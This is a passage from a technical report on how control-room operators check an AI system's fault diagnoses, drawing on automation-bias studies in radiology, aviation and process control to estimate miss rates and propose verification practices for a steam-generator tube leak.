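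The results on situation awareness are less certain. Abbas and colleagues state in their summary that AI support increased awareness, but their detailed results show lower scores in the AI group. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) also report a trade-off in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, in which awareness may fall as people come to depend on the system's guidance. The way the researchers measured awareness weakens both findings. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Experiment data* that the researchers questioned most participants at set times, usually in minutes 6, 8 and 12, but questioned the AI group right after particular actions. Some of the questions differed too. Participants without AI had to say which alarm they should check first, while those with AI had to say what the suggestion was about. These differences may partly explain the AI group's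 lower scores.

The choice of volunteers also limits the trial. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, who had known the simulated plant for about an hour. Licensed operators can judge a proposal against years of experience, so they might gain less from AI guidance than the students did, and they would also have more awareness to lose. Because the students were new to the system, the trial cannot show what happens after a year in which it has almost always been right. All participants went through the scenarios in the same order, so practice and fatigue may have affected the results for the alarm flood.

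The trial's most serious limit for a verifier is that it did not measure whether people would notice wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as ideal in the experiment and counted departures from them as errors, so following the advice was the right thing to do. In the tube-leak example, the same readiness to follow suggestions would have led the crew to isolate the wrong generator.

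The observations of individual behaviour are useful despite these limits. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion immediately and that others skipped crucial steps while following it. One person pressed the emergency shutdown button by mistake because it was the same blue as the button for closing a diagram. Eye-tracking by Abbas and colleagues showed that some participants looked only at the AI's suggestions, others only at the procedures, and a few compared the two.

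Comparing the AI's suggestions with the on-screen procedures didn't always help. The two covered much the same steps in different forms, and participants who tried to follow both sometimes saw conflicts between them, after which they tended to stop using the AI. A designer can avoid this by marking each proposed step in the procedure itself and stating any difference. Amazu and colleagues also noticed that some participants ignored the AI until they realised they had no time to work through the procedures. These participants turned to its advice when they were least able to check it, which is a reason to have operators note their own diagnosis before the proposal appears.

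## Estimating how many wrong proposals operators will miss

Even with a good display, an operator will approve some wrong proposals. Anyone who relies on her check as a safeguard needs an estimate of her miss rate, the share of wrong proposals that she approves. The formaldehyde trial could not provide one, because its researchers treated every suggestion from the AI as correct. Researchers in medicine and aviation have planted wrong advice, and their results are the best starting point for estimating the miss rate in a control room.

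### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants because it is usually right. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not report it. An operator can be complacent for years without making a mistake if the machine makes none. She can also check thoroughly and still show bias. For example, she may look at every reading for generators A and B, then dismiss the rising level in A as a passing fluctuation because the screen has already identified B as the faulty one.

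Complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, so a missed error alone doesn't prove it. An operator can sensibly give less attention to a machine that errs once in 10,000 proposals than to one that errs once in ten, and she will still miss an error now and then. To call her complacent, an investigator has to show that she checked too little, given the error rate, the harm a mistake could do and her other work at the time.

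Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and traced both problems to attention. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An operator who is feeding two steam generators by hand sees a level drift as soon as she neglects it, but usually nothing happens if she doesn't check the machine, so her attention moves to the feedwater. Bias depends on similar processes, since a message about B draws her attention away from A.

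In this account, an operator has no fixed miss rate that a designer could look up, because the rate depends on the person, the situation and the machine together. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented bias. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), however, reports that pilots' training can reduce these effects, though not eliminate them, if it exposes pilots to deliberate failures of the automation and doesn't just warn them.

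### Wrong proposals and unreported faults

If A is leaking, an operator who approves a proposal that identifies B as the leak makes an error of commission, and one who fails to notice the leak when the machine reports nothing makes an error of omission. Stein explains omission by people's assumption that no message means no fault, although the fault may be one that the machine can't detect or wasn't trained on.

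A designer needs separate estimates for errors of commission and omission. A wrong proposal prompts the operator to check something, whereas an unreported fault gives her no prompt. The two rates also have different denominators. The commission rate is the share of wrong proposals that the crew approved. The omission rate is the share of real faults missed by the machine that the crew also missed, and a log of proposals doesn't record those faults.

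### What wrong advice did to radiologists

Some of the clearest numbers come from radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

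Very experienced radiologists reading mammograms chose the correct category in 82.3% of cases when the AI's suggestion was right and in 45.5% when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did far worse when it was wrong. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the study's journal, the very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of practice. The 45.5% figure comes from 60 readings.

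The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% does not show how much harm the wrong advice did, because the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. They acknowledged this limitation, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. Correct suggestions may have raised the first figure, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the others. If the radiologists would have scored 65% without AI, for instance, wrong advice would have lowered their score by about 20 percentage points, not 37.

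A newer pilot study does have an unaided baseline. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the study, which a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 with a cancer that the AI had missed. In those 14 cases, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Remembering any of the cases should have helped readers the second time, so memory can't explain the fall.

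The 71% is an unaided detection rate, the share of specified errors that people find without the machine's help. A designer needs this baseline to separate errors the machine causes from those people would have made anyway. The table compares these experiments with two others that Stein summarises, one on heart traces (ECGs) and one on written patient cases.

| Task and people | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with wrong or missing advice | What the comparison was |
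|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram categories, 5 very experienced readers (Dratsch and colleagues) | 82.3% | 45.5% | Correct advice |
| The same, 11 moderately experienced readers | 81.3% | 24.8% | Correct advice |
| The same, 11 inexperienced readers | 79.7% | 19.8% | Correct advice |
| Cancers that the AI missed, 10 readers (AuntMinnie) | 71% | 39% | No advice |
| ECGs, junior doctors (Stein) | 57% | 48% | No advice |
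| Written cases, clinicians in 13 US states (Stein) | Baseline | 11.3 points below baseline | No advice |

With wrong advice, accuracy is 37 to 60 points lower than with correct advice and 9 to 32 points lower than with no advice. The second range is a better guide to the harm wrong advice does, but the first comparison includes the figure a designer of a consent-mode system needs: how often people were right when the machine was wrong. The very experienced readers were right less than half the time in those cases.

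Written explanations hardly helped in the experiment with written cases. With explanations added to the biased advice, the clinicians still scored 9.1 points below their baseline, and the difference from their score with unexplained advice was not statistically significant.

### False prompts and missed cancers

The Nottingham study also included 14 healthy cases in which the AI marked something as suspicious. On these cases, by contrast, readers did better with the AI, correctly leaving them alone 39% of the time, compared with 21% without it. The researchers concluded that suppliers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks.

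That advice doesn't apply directly to a tube leak. A report of a leak in a sound plant would resemble a false mark, but a report of a leak in B when A is leaking combines a false mark on B with a missed leak in A, and the operator has to catch both errors. The tool also showed readers how suspicious each mark was. In one healthy case that AuntMinnie describes, six of the ten readers marked something unaided and only two did so with the AI, which had displayed three marks scored at 10% to 35%. Readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance, whereas a score of 96% beside a proposal encourages the operator to approve it.

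The eye-tracking results suggest that where people look may be a poor measure of how well they check. For the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences are small compared with the fall in detection from 71% to 39%. The averages don't show how long readers looked at the cancer itself, but they suggest that people can look at an image almost as much as before and find far less in it. Similarly, a record that the operator opened the display for A would not prove that she considered the readings there.

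Automation can still help even when people check it poorly. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has 100 leaks and the machine fails to report five. At the radiologists' rates, used here only to give a sense of scale, a crew that finds 71% of those five would miss about 1.5 leaks, and a crew that finds 39% would miss about three. Without the machine, a crew that found 71% of all the leaks would miss 29.

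*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, cites a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez grades the evidence of harm from relying on AI as weaker, because it comes from single studies or from designs with serious limits, and concludes that it does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. However, when the machine is rarely wrong, people can miss most of its errors and still do better overall than they did alone.

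### From radiologists to control rooms

Like operators verifying a machine's proposals, mammogram readers have the evidence in front of them and can overrule the machine. But each reader decided alone from still images, whereas a control-room crew can watch the plant respond, follow a procedure and confer, which should help the crew. However, 30% of the suggestions in the main mammogram set were wrong. A crew whose machine is wrong once in 200 proposals has much less reason to expect an error, and it has to look for one while managing a disturbance.

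Flight simulator studies come closer to the operator's situation in some ways, because the participants were professionals dealing with an abnormal event. Stein reports that pilots followed incorrect recommendations that contradicted other evidence and their own earlier assessments. Some shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they would not. The operator faces a similar choice when the machine proposes to isolate B and other instruments show conflicting readings. Designers should therefore not estimate a miss rate by asking operators what they would do. The pilots' miss rate is harder to apply to plants, because pilots learn to act on some alerts within seconds, while the crew in the tube-leak example has minutes and needs a supervisor's consent.

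High stakes do not guarantee careful checking either. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British and a US aircraft in Iraq after the system had classified them as threats, killing three people. A later analysis, which Stein cites, blamed training that had put too little emphasis on checking the system's classifications, and unwarranted trust in them. The warning about training and organisation applies to plants too, but we can't calculate a miss rate from this case without also knowing how many wrong classifications crews had stopped.

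The Halden experiment with licensed nuclear crews, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, can't be used to estimate how many wrong proposals operators will miss either, because the crews received no wrong advice. According to Wickens and colleagues, a suitable test would include a system that suggests wrong steps, which invites errors of commission, or one that fails to tell the operator about a critical plant state, which invites errors of omission.

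The NRC has drawn on controlled experiments at Halden, a database of training scenarios with licensed operators, and laboratory studies of novices, and considers that each has strengths and weaknesses. None of them will yield a miss rate for wrong diagnoses unless the scenarios include wrong diagnoses. Until then, a designer has to work with a range of miss rates, such as 25% to 75%. The moderately experienced radiologists had a miss rate of about 75%. No group in that experiment had a rate as low as 25%, so a designer who wants to use that figure should have results from the plant's own crews.

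### Counting errors and objections

Suppose the machine makes 10,000 proposals across a large fleet, and 50 of them are wrong. (All figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study.) If operators catch 75% of the wrong ones, they miss 12.5 on average. If they catch 25%, they miss 37.5. Operators also object to some correct proposals. If they object to 2% of the 9,950 correct ones, they make 199 mistaken objections.

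| | Operators catch 75% | Operators catch 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals stopped | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 199 | 199 |
| All objections | 236.5 | 211.5 |
| Share of objections that are right | 16% | 6% |

Even the better operators are wrong about five times out of six when they object, because wrong proposals are so rare. They reject 75% of wrong proposals and only 2% of correct ones, but they see 199 correct proposals for every wrong one.

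An operator knows little about these averages, but she knows what happened when she objected. If each objection has the same chance of being right, there is a 71% chance that her first two will both be mistaken. Each mistaken objection holds up a correct action during a disturbance, and she has to explain it to the supervisor. She could naturally conclude that the machine is more reliable than she is and object only when she is nearly certain.

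If crews become more reluctant in this way, they might reject only 0.5% of correct proposals but catch only half of the wrong ones. Mistaken objections would fall from 199 to about 50, and the share of objections that are right would rise from a sixth to a third. A manager who tracked that share would think the crews had improved, but the number of wrong proposals that get through would have doubled, from 12.5 to 25. The share of correct objections is therefore a poor measure of performance and an even worse basis for praise or blame.

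The assumed 2% may also be too low. In one trial that Sánchez reviewed, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently failed to get or use much of the correct advice the model could have given. The trial gives no rejection rate because they were consulting a chatbot, not approving proposals, but people who accept wrong advice too readily in one setting may make too little use of good advice in another.

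A low error rate also changes the comparison between consent mode and automatic mode, which earlier assumed that 5% of proposals were wrong. If 0.5% are wrong, operators catch 75% of those, and the harms are the same as before, consent mode prevents 0.375 units of harm per proposal. Rejecting correct proposals causes about one unit and waiting for approval another half, so automatic mode does less harm overall. If an objection triggers a quick second check instead of cancelling the action, most of the harm from rejecting correct proposals disappears, but the half unit from waiting still exceeds the harm prevented. Consent mode then needs a different justification, such as a shorter wait or a wrong isolation that does much more harm than the assumed 100 units.

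### Causes that mislead both the machine and the operator

The count so far assumes that the operator has sound evidence whenever the machine is wrong. The swapped radiation monitors break that assumption. Designers can include such cases with the formula

P(missed error) = *p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*].

Here *p* is the machine's error rate, *s* is the share of its errors whose cause also distorts the operator's evidence, and *m* is the fraction she misses of the other errors, which make up 1 − *s* of the total. The formula assumes that she misses every error whose cause distorts her evidence.

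With *p* = 0.005, *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.25, the bracket is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the result is 0.002. If *s* were zero, the result would be 0.00125. Raising *s* from zero to 0.2 would therefore increase the number of wrong proposals that get through from 12.5 to 20 per 10,000 proposals, and lower the crew's overall catch rate from 75% to 60%. The next table shows the number that get through for other values.

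| Share of errors with a shared cause (*s*) | *m* = 0.25 | *m* = 0.50 | *m* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 27.5 | 35 | 42.5 |

Shared causes add the most missed errors when operators are otherwise good at catching them. At *m* = 0.25, raising *s* from 0 to 0.4 more than doubles the number of missed errors. At *m* = 0.75, the same increase adds only five, because careless operators would have missed most of those errors anyway.

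We can also use the formula to compare improvements. Starting from 20 missed errors in 10,000 proposals, better checking that lowers *m* from 0.25 to 0.10 would reduce the number to 14. Separating the operator's evidence from the machine's, so that *s* falls from 0.2 to 0.05, would reduce it to 14.4. More careful checking alone cannot bring the rate of missed errors below *p* × *s*, which is ten in 10,000 proposals when *s* is 0.2.

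Engineers can estimate *s* by listing the ways the machine could reach a wrong diagnosis and working out what the operator's own readings would show in each case. The result depends on which readings she uses. For example, swapped monitors are a shared cause if she looks only at the radiation reading for B, but not if she also compares the water levels in A and B. A plant that changes how its operators check proposals therefore has to estimate *s* again.

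Operators and machines can make the same error even when no instrument is faulty, because some cases are hard for both. In the Nottingham study, unaided readers correctly left alone only 21% of the healthy cases that the AI had falsely marked. The readers and the AI evidently had trouble with the same images, though the set was small and selected. A tube leak soon after shutdown, when both water levels have dropped and radiation readings are fading, could be difficult for the operator and the machine in the same way. If engineers measure *m* only with obvious errors, they will underestimate it for the errors the machine actually makes.

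A second person's check needs the same scrutiny. If the operator misses 25% of the 50 wrong proposals and the supervisor independently misses 25% of those that reach him, both miss 6.25%, or about three. If he relies on her reading of the instruments, they still miss 12.5 of the 50. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. That result concerns errors of omission, but Parasuraman and Manzey also found that automation bias can affect team decisions. An analyst should not multiply the two miss rates without evidence that the second check is independent.

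### Why a better machine makes the miss rate harder to know

A plant can measure *m* in service only from wrong proposals. At an error rate of 0.5%, 10,000 proposals include about 50 wrong ones. If operators catch 37 of them, the catch rate is 74%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 85%. If engineers make the machine ten times as reliable, the same number of proposals includes about five wrong ones. If operators catch four of those, the interval runs from about 28% to 99%, which is too wide to be of much use to the owner.

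Even if operators catch all five wrong proposals, their true miss rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, they would have to catch 59 wrong proposals in a row. No single plant will see enough tube-leak diagnoses for that, because it would take about 11,800 proposals on average to produce 59 wrong ones if one in 200 is wrong, and about 118,000 if one in 2,000 is.

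Service records also tend to overstate the share of errors that crews catch. An error that the operator catches leaves an objection in the log, but an approved error appears only if somebody later discovers that the diagnosis was wrong. Engineers should discover that a steam generator was isolated by mistake when they inspect its tubes, but a mistaken minor adjustment may go unnoticed. If operators catch 37.5 of 50 errors and only half of the others are ever discovered, their catch rate appears to be 86% when it is really 75%.

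Averages over repeated errors can also mislead, because people who have seen a machine fail may check it more closely and catch later failures more easily. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first failure after a period of repeated correct performance, and examined wrong advice separately from missing advice. First failures are the better model for a plant. An operator who receives 20 proposals a year, one in 200 of them wrong, will receive a wrong one about once every ten years, so most of the errors she faces will feel like the first.

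The miss rate may also rise as errors become rarer. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which users of a reliable aid start accepting its outputs with little scrutiny, and suggests that an aid with 95% accuracy may do the most harm after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Operators' diagnostic skill can fade over the same period. An estimate of *m* from the first year of service is then out of date by the fifth, even if it was accurate at the time.

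Whether reduced checking outweighs an improvement in the machine depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose engineers halve the machine's error rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, but the operators' miss rate rises from 25% to 60% because they check less. Ignoring shared causes, the number of wrong proposals that get through rises from 12.5 to 15 in 10,000. A tenfold improvement can't have this result, because the machine then makes only five errors in 10,000 proposals, fewer than the 12.5 that operators missed before. An owner who makes a modest upgrade should therefore measure the miss rate again with planted errors in a simulator, because at the new error rate a change could take decades to detect in service.

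## Working practices that keep the check independent

A plant can change what its operators do in the minutes around a proposal, though it can't choose their miss rate. Some practices help an operator find errors that her readings reveal, which lowers *m* in the formula for missed errors. Others give the crew readings that the machine's fault has not affected, which lowers *s*. Practices that the crew carries out during a leak use some of the 20 minutes it has to isolate generator B, while the rest take time at shift handover or in training. Any of them can become a formality. Most of the evidence comes from students, online volunteers and pilots, so it is a better guide to how people tend to behave than to how often plant operators would miss an error.

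### Recording a diagnosis first

The simplest practice is to reverse the usual order and have operators record their own diagnosis before they see the machine's. For example, when the machine detects a tube leak in one of two steam generators, the screen reports the leak but not which generator is leaking. The operator compares generators A and B, enters "A", "B" or "cannot tell yet", and only then sees the machine's answer.

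Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order on 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also gave a rating, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a judgement with the rating off the screen. The other group judged first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it.

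In the third case, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating were right, against 36.8% of those who saw it first. Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the rating. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right final answer, against 34.2% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Of the 74 people who judged first, only ten adopted the wrong rating, while 32 chose "medium". An operator deciding whether to isolate a generator has no such middle option, but she can still hedge by waiting while the water rises.

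A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and clearer witness statements, showed the same pattern. People who judged first did better until they saw the wrong advice. Afterwards, 31.3% of them got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of the other group. But the evidence is mixed. Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, on the carbohydrates in meals, in which people who judged first did better and followed wrong advice less often.

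In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, people's first answers had no consequences, since in the final step they confirmed or changed the AI's rating and did not have to defend their own. A plant can do better by keeping the operator's entry on the screen beside the machine's and requiring a further test whenever the two differ. Agudo and colleagues similarly suggest that a third party should settle disagreements, which in a control room could be the supervisor.

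The instrument check takes an average of four minutes whether operators do it before or after seeing the machine's answer, so recording their own judgment first adds only the time to make an entry, perhaps half a minute. It also leads to an unnecessary test when the operator is wrong and the machine is right. Operators have stopped judging first when they enter "cannot tell yet" within seconds to reveal the answer. A log of entries and their timing would show this.

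### Habits learned from the machine

Even a sincere first diagnosis may not be independent. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 199 online volunteers sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. Half had help from a supposed AI that was wrong about every sample with a particular 40:60 mix and right about the rest. Volunteers with the AI's help misclassified 35% of the 40:60 samples, compared with 6% for those without it. After the AI was removed, the first group still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the second. The first group also tended to sort new, evenly mixed samples in the direction of the AI's mistake.

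Vicente and Matute then found that working unaided first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. In an experiment with 197 volunteers, those who began unaided got 7% of the 40:60 samples wrong, then 37% once the AI started advising them. Those who began with the AI got 37% wrong with it and 33% after it was switched off. About 81% of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

The task was brief and purely visual, so the percentages do not transfer to operators with years of training. But if a diagnostic system tends to attribute ambiguous cases to B, its users may learn to do the same. They would then make the same errors as the machine even if they used separate instruments, which raises *s*. Scheduled manual practice on cases where the instructor knows the answer gives operators another source to learn from.

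### A second person with different instruments

A second check adds the most when it uses different evidence. One operator can diagnose a leak from the water levels and feedwater flows in steam generators A and B, while a colleague uses the radiation readings. Each enters a diagnosis before hearing the other's.

Adding a second person does not by itself provide this independence. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had failed to report, and to follow its directives when other information contradicted them. Related experiments with students and professional pilots also found automation bias in crews. These experiments compared crews with individuals and varied their instructions and displays, but did not test crews that divide the instruments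 between their members. The case for dividing them therefore rests on calculations about shared causes of error.

The supervisor also must not settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose A is leaking and a technician has swapped the radiation monitors. The operator sees A filling and enters "A", while her colleague and the machine both enter "B". The colleague and the machine have read the same monitors, so each answer rests on one kind of evidence. The supervisor should compare the instrument readings and treat the conflict as unresolved.

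The operator and the colleague work in parallel, so the crew loses almost no time. However, the check occupies the colleague for about four minutes, during which somebody still has to watch the reactor's pressure. The two checks become less independent when the colleague glances at the operator's screen or repeats an answer he has overheard. Swapping roles in training helps because each person learns to make either check alone.

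### Accountability and reasons

Holding people accountable for the result may not make them check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this link afterwards, and it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more.

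Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, found no benefit from imposed responsibility either. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten job applicants using a computer's ratings, which contained deliberate errors. One group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it. This group neither checked significantly more nor chose better than people who had received only basic instructions. The researchers never collected the explanations, so they tested the effect of telling people they would have to give reasons, not the effect of giving them. They also cite earlier research in which people performed better when they were accountable for how they decided, but not when they were accountable for the outcome. A supervisor who follows that finding would also review some checks that ended well, not just those that ended badly.

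A plant that asks operators to give reasons for refusing a proposed action should also ask for reasons when they approve one, because otherwise approving is easier. A similar imbalance exists in RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes its rating needs another person to validate the change. Officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The extra step may not be why they disagree so rarely, but it gives them a reason to agree.

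The operator should enter her reason as readings, such as "A rising with feedwater stopped, B steady", before any valve moves. Pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so an explanation written later may describe evidence that nobody saw. Software can store the actual readings beside the entry. If the operator gives her reason together with her first diagnosis, she can do both in the same half minute. Reasons turn into stock phrases over time, especially if the software fills them in from the machine's own explanation.

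### Warnings about the machine's errors

Another group in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. In the first of two tasks, they opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, against 8.3 for the group with basic instructions. They rated their decisions more highly, but did not choose significantly better, with 4.4 correct applicants out of five against 4.1. A plant that measured only page views and operators' confidence would therefore have judged this warning a success. The experiment is weak evidence that warnings never help, though, because scores this close to the maximum left little room for improvement.

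Operators can also miss a machine's mistakes even when they know it makes them. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes simulated flight tasks in which 40 students had a computer aid. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. When the two conflicted, the students still followed the aid in an average of 3.9 cases out of six. They did so even though they underestimated how often its directives were right, putting it at about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

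Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong directives they followed, but not the number of unreported events they missed. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people with this training did better than those who were only prompted to verify.

A warning that tells the operator what to compare, such as "a technician reconnected both steam-line monitors yesterday", is probably more useful than a general one such as "the system can make mistakes". The outgoing crew can pass on these warnings in a minute at shift handover. They should cover only the instruments that distinguish A from B, because people will stop listening if they hear about every maintenance job.

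### Planting wrong proposals

An organisation can also test its users by deliberately giving them wrong advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. Users who reject the planted mistake pass the drill, and those who accept it get a warning, then a training course if the problem continues. The paper reports no trials of the idea. The nearest support comes from process-control experiments summarised by Kupfer and colleagues, in which people who had met the system's errors in training relied on it less afterwards.

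Bye suggests going further. In what he calls a "wild idea", a language model would give operators good and bad advice in random order so that they had to stay active. He offers this as a research question, concedes that it may be too wild, and does not say whether he means it for a live plant.

In a live plant, planted errors could easily do more harm than the errors they help people catch. Suppose the owner of the earlier fleet, with 10,000 proposals of which 50 are wrong, adds 500 planted errors. If the extra practice raises the operators' catch rate from 75% to 90%, they miss five of the real errors instead of 12.5. But they also approve 50 of the planted ones, so 55 wrong proposals get through. At these rates, planting more than 75 errors would let through more wrong proposals than the original 12.5.

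Software could block a planted proposal after the operator approves it, but only if the proposal is known to be wrong. During a real leak, nobody knows that for certain. If the machine diagnoses B when the correct diagnosis is A, and the software substitutes A, the planted proposal is correct. Even a planted error that the operator catches takes minutes and gives her reason to doubt the next correct proposal. If operators began to reject 5% of correct proposals instead of 2%, mistaken objections would rise from 199 to about 500. A fake scam email carries much less risk, because an employee who falls for it does no damage.

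Hunter and colleagues advise against live drills where the risk is always too high, and give nuclear command and control as the example. They also warn that time pressure, irreversible decisions and a lack of fail-safes make a drill harder to stop in time, and a tube leak involves at least time pressure.

In a simulator, the instructor knows which tube is leaking and no real valve moves. Instead of planting the message, engineers can also swap the simulated radiation signals so that the plant's own diagnostic software reaches the wrong conclusion. The drill then includes any evidence that misleads both the machine and the crew. The drawback is that crews expect trouble in a simulator, so they will probably catch more errors there than at work. Instructors can reduce this difference by not announcing the drills and by making most proposals correct.

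Simulator drills use training time, including time for a debriefing, but take none from a real disturbance. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make staff anxious and recommend that organisers monitor morale. They also recommend the debriefing because people may over-correct and start to reject good advice. Instructors should therefore count wrongly rejected proposals as well as wrongly approved ones. They also need to vary the faults, or crews will learn to look for little besides swapped monitors.

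### Software that models the operator's load

These practices assume that the operator has attention to spare. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to recognise when the operator does not have it. One part turns written procedures into a sequence of actions on the control-room screens. Another runs a simulated operator through that sequence, using ACT-R, a computer model of human attention and memory. It predicts how long the work will take and where a person might get confused. A third uses a language model to estimate the chance of human error from the working conditions.

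A component called the Governance Safety Gate combines the estimates into a single risk and compares it with a threshold. If the risk is low, the software may give minor help, such as finding the right screen. If it is high, the software can only suggest actions, explain the risk and wait for the operator's approval.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a full-scope simulator of a gas-cooled reactor, using procedures from a shutdown test. They say they recruited three graduate students but later refer to six participants. Each person worked for 20 to 40 minutes. They compared the predicted times with cursor-movement records and the predicted workload with questionnaires, and report close agreement in both cases.

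The results therefore concern predictions about the operator. Xiao and colleagues claim that the validation shows NuHF-Claw restraining unsafe recommendations, but they report no trial in which it stopped a wrong one, and they do not compare people's decisions with and without the gate. They leave trials with control-room crews to future work.

The design also has a drawback, because the gate asks for the operator's approval when it estimates that she is overloaded, which is when she is least able to check. This keeps the software from acting alone, but a hurried approval adds little protection. A plant could use the same estimate to pass the check to a colleague or to hold back less urgent messages. The error estimate can take up to 150 seconds, an eighth of the 20-minute budget if the crew has to wait for it. Operators might also come to treat a low-risk result as confirmation of the diagnosis,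 although the gate estimates the risk of human error, not which generator is leaking.

The students also used a paper card, circling each step when they read it and crossing it out after they had done it. Xiao and colleagues credit the card with eliminating skipped steps, but they report no sessions without it for comparison. Marking the card takes seconds per step, and it becomes less effective when people mark several steps at once.

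### A routine for the leaking tube

The routine starts at shift handover and takes about two minutes to prepare. The supervisor names one person to check water and another to check radiation, and the outgoing crew reports any recent work on the instruments for A and B. If a leak occurs, the crew follows the steps below. The times are illustrative and based on the earlier budget, with shorter steps.

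| Step | Average crew (minutes) | Slow crew (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a message that reports a tube leak without naming the generator | 2 | 3.2 |
| Compare A and B, one person using water and the other radiation | 4 | 6.4 |
| Enter a generator and the deciding readings, separately | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reveal the machine's answer beside both entries | 1 | 1.6 |
| Supervisor compares the evidence and decides | 1 | 1.6 |
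| Isolate the generator with a single command | 1 | 1.6 |
| Total | 9.5 | 15.2 |

The slow crews finish inside the 16-minute limit that leaves four minutes to correct an error. The assumption that they take 1.6 times as long is reasonable, because under the lognormal distribution that Xiao and colleagues take from NRC guidance, with a shape parameter of 0.28, about one crew in twenty would take longer than 1.6 times the median. If a crew has made no entry by minute 11, the screen shows the machine's answer anyway, and a slow crew can still finish by minute 15.8.

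If the two entries and the machine's answer do not all agree, nobody isolates either generator yet. If water covers the tubes in both generators, the crew briefly stops the feedwater to both and isolates the one whose level keeps rising. The test takes two minutes on average, so a slow crew finishes at 18.4 minutes, which is within the deadline but uses up most of the margin.

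## Keeping the skill to diagnose and operate by hand

The routine for the leaking tube assumes that two operators can each compare A with B and diagnose the problem without help. Operators who learned the job as initiators can probably do this today. After ten years of approving proposals, they may no longer be able to, and the crew could find this out during a leak, when the diagnostic system is down or wrong.

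### Three skills that fade at different speeds

An operator who handles a tube leak alone uses three skills. The first is manual control, such as feeding a steam generator so that its level settles instead of swinging. The second is diagnosis, which here means working out from the readings which generator is leaking. The third is knowledge of how the plant behaves, for example that the levels in both steam generators drop when the turbine stops.

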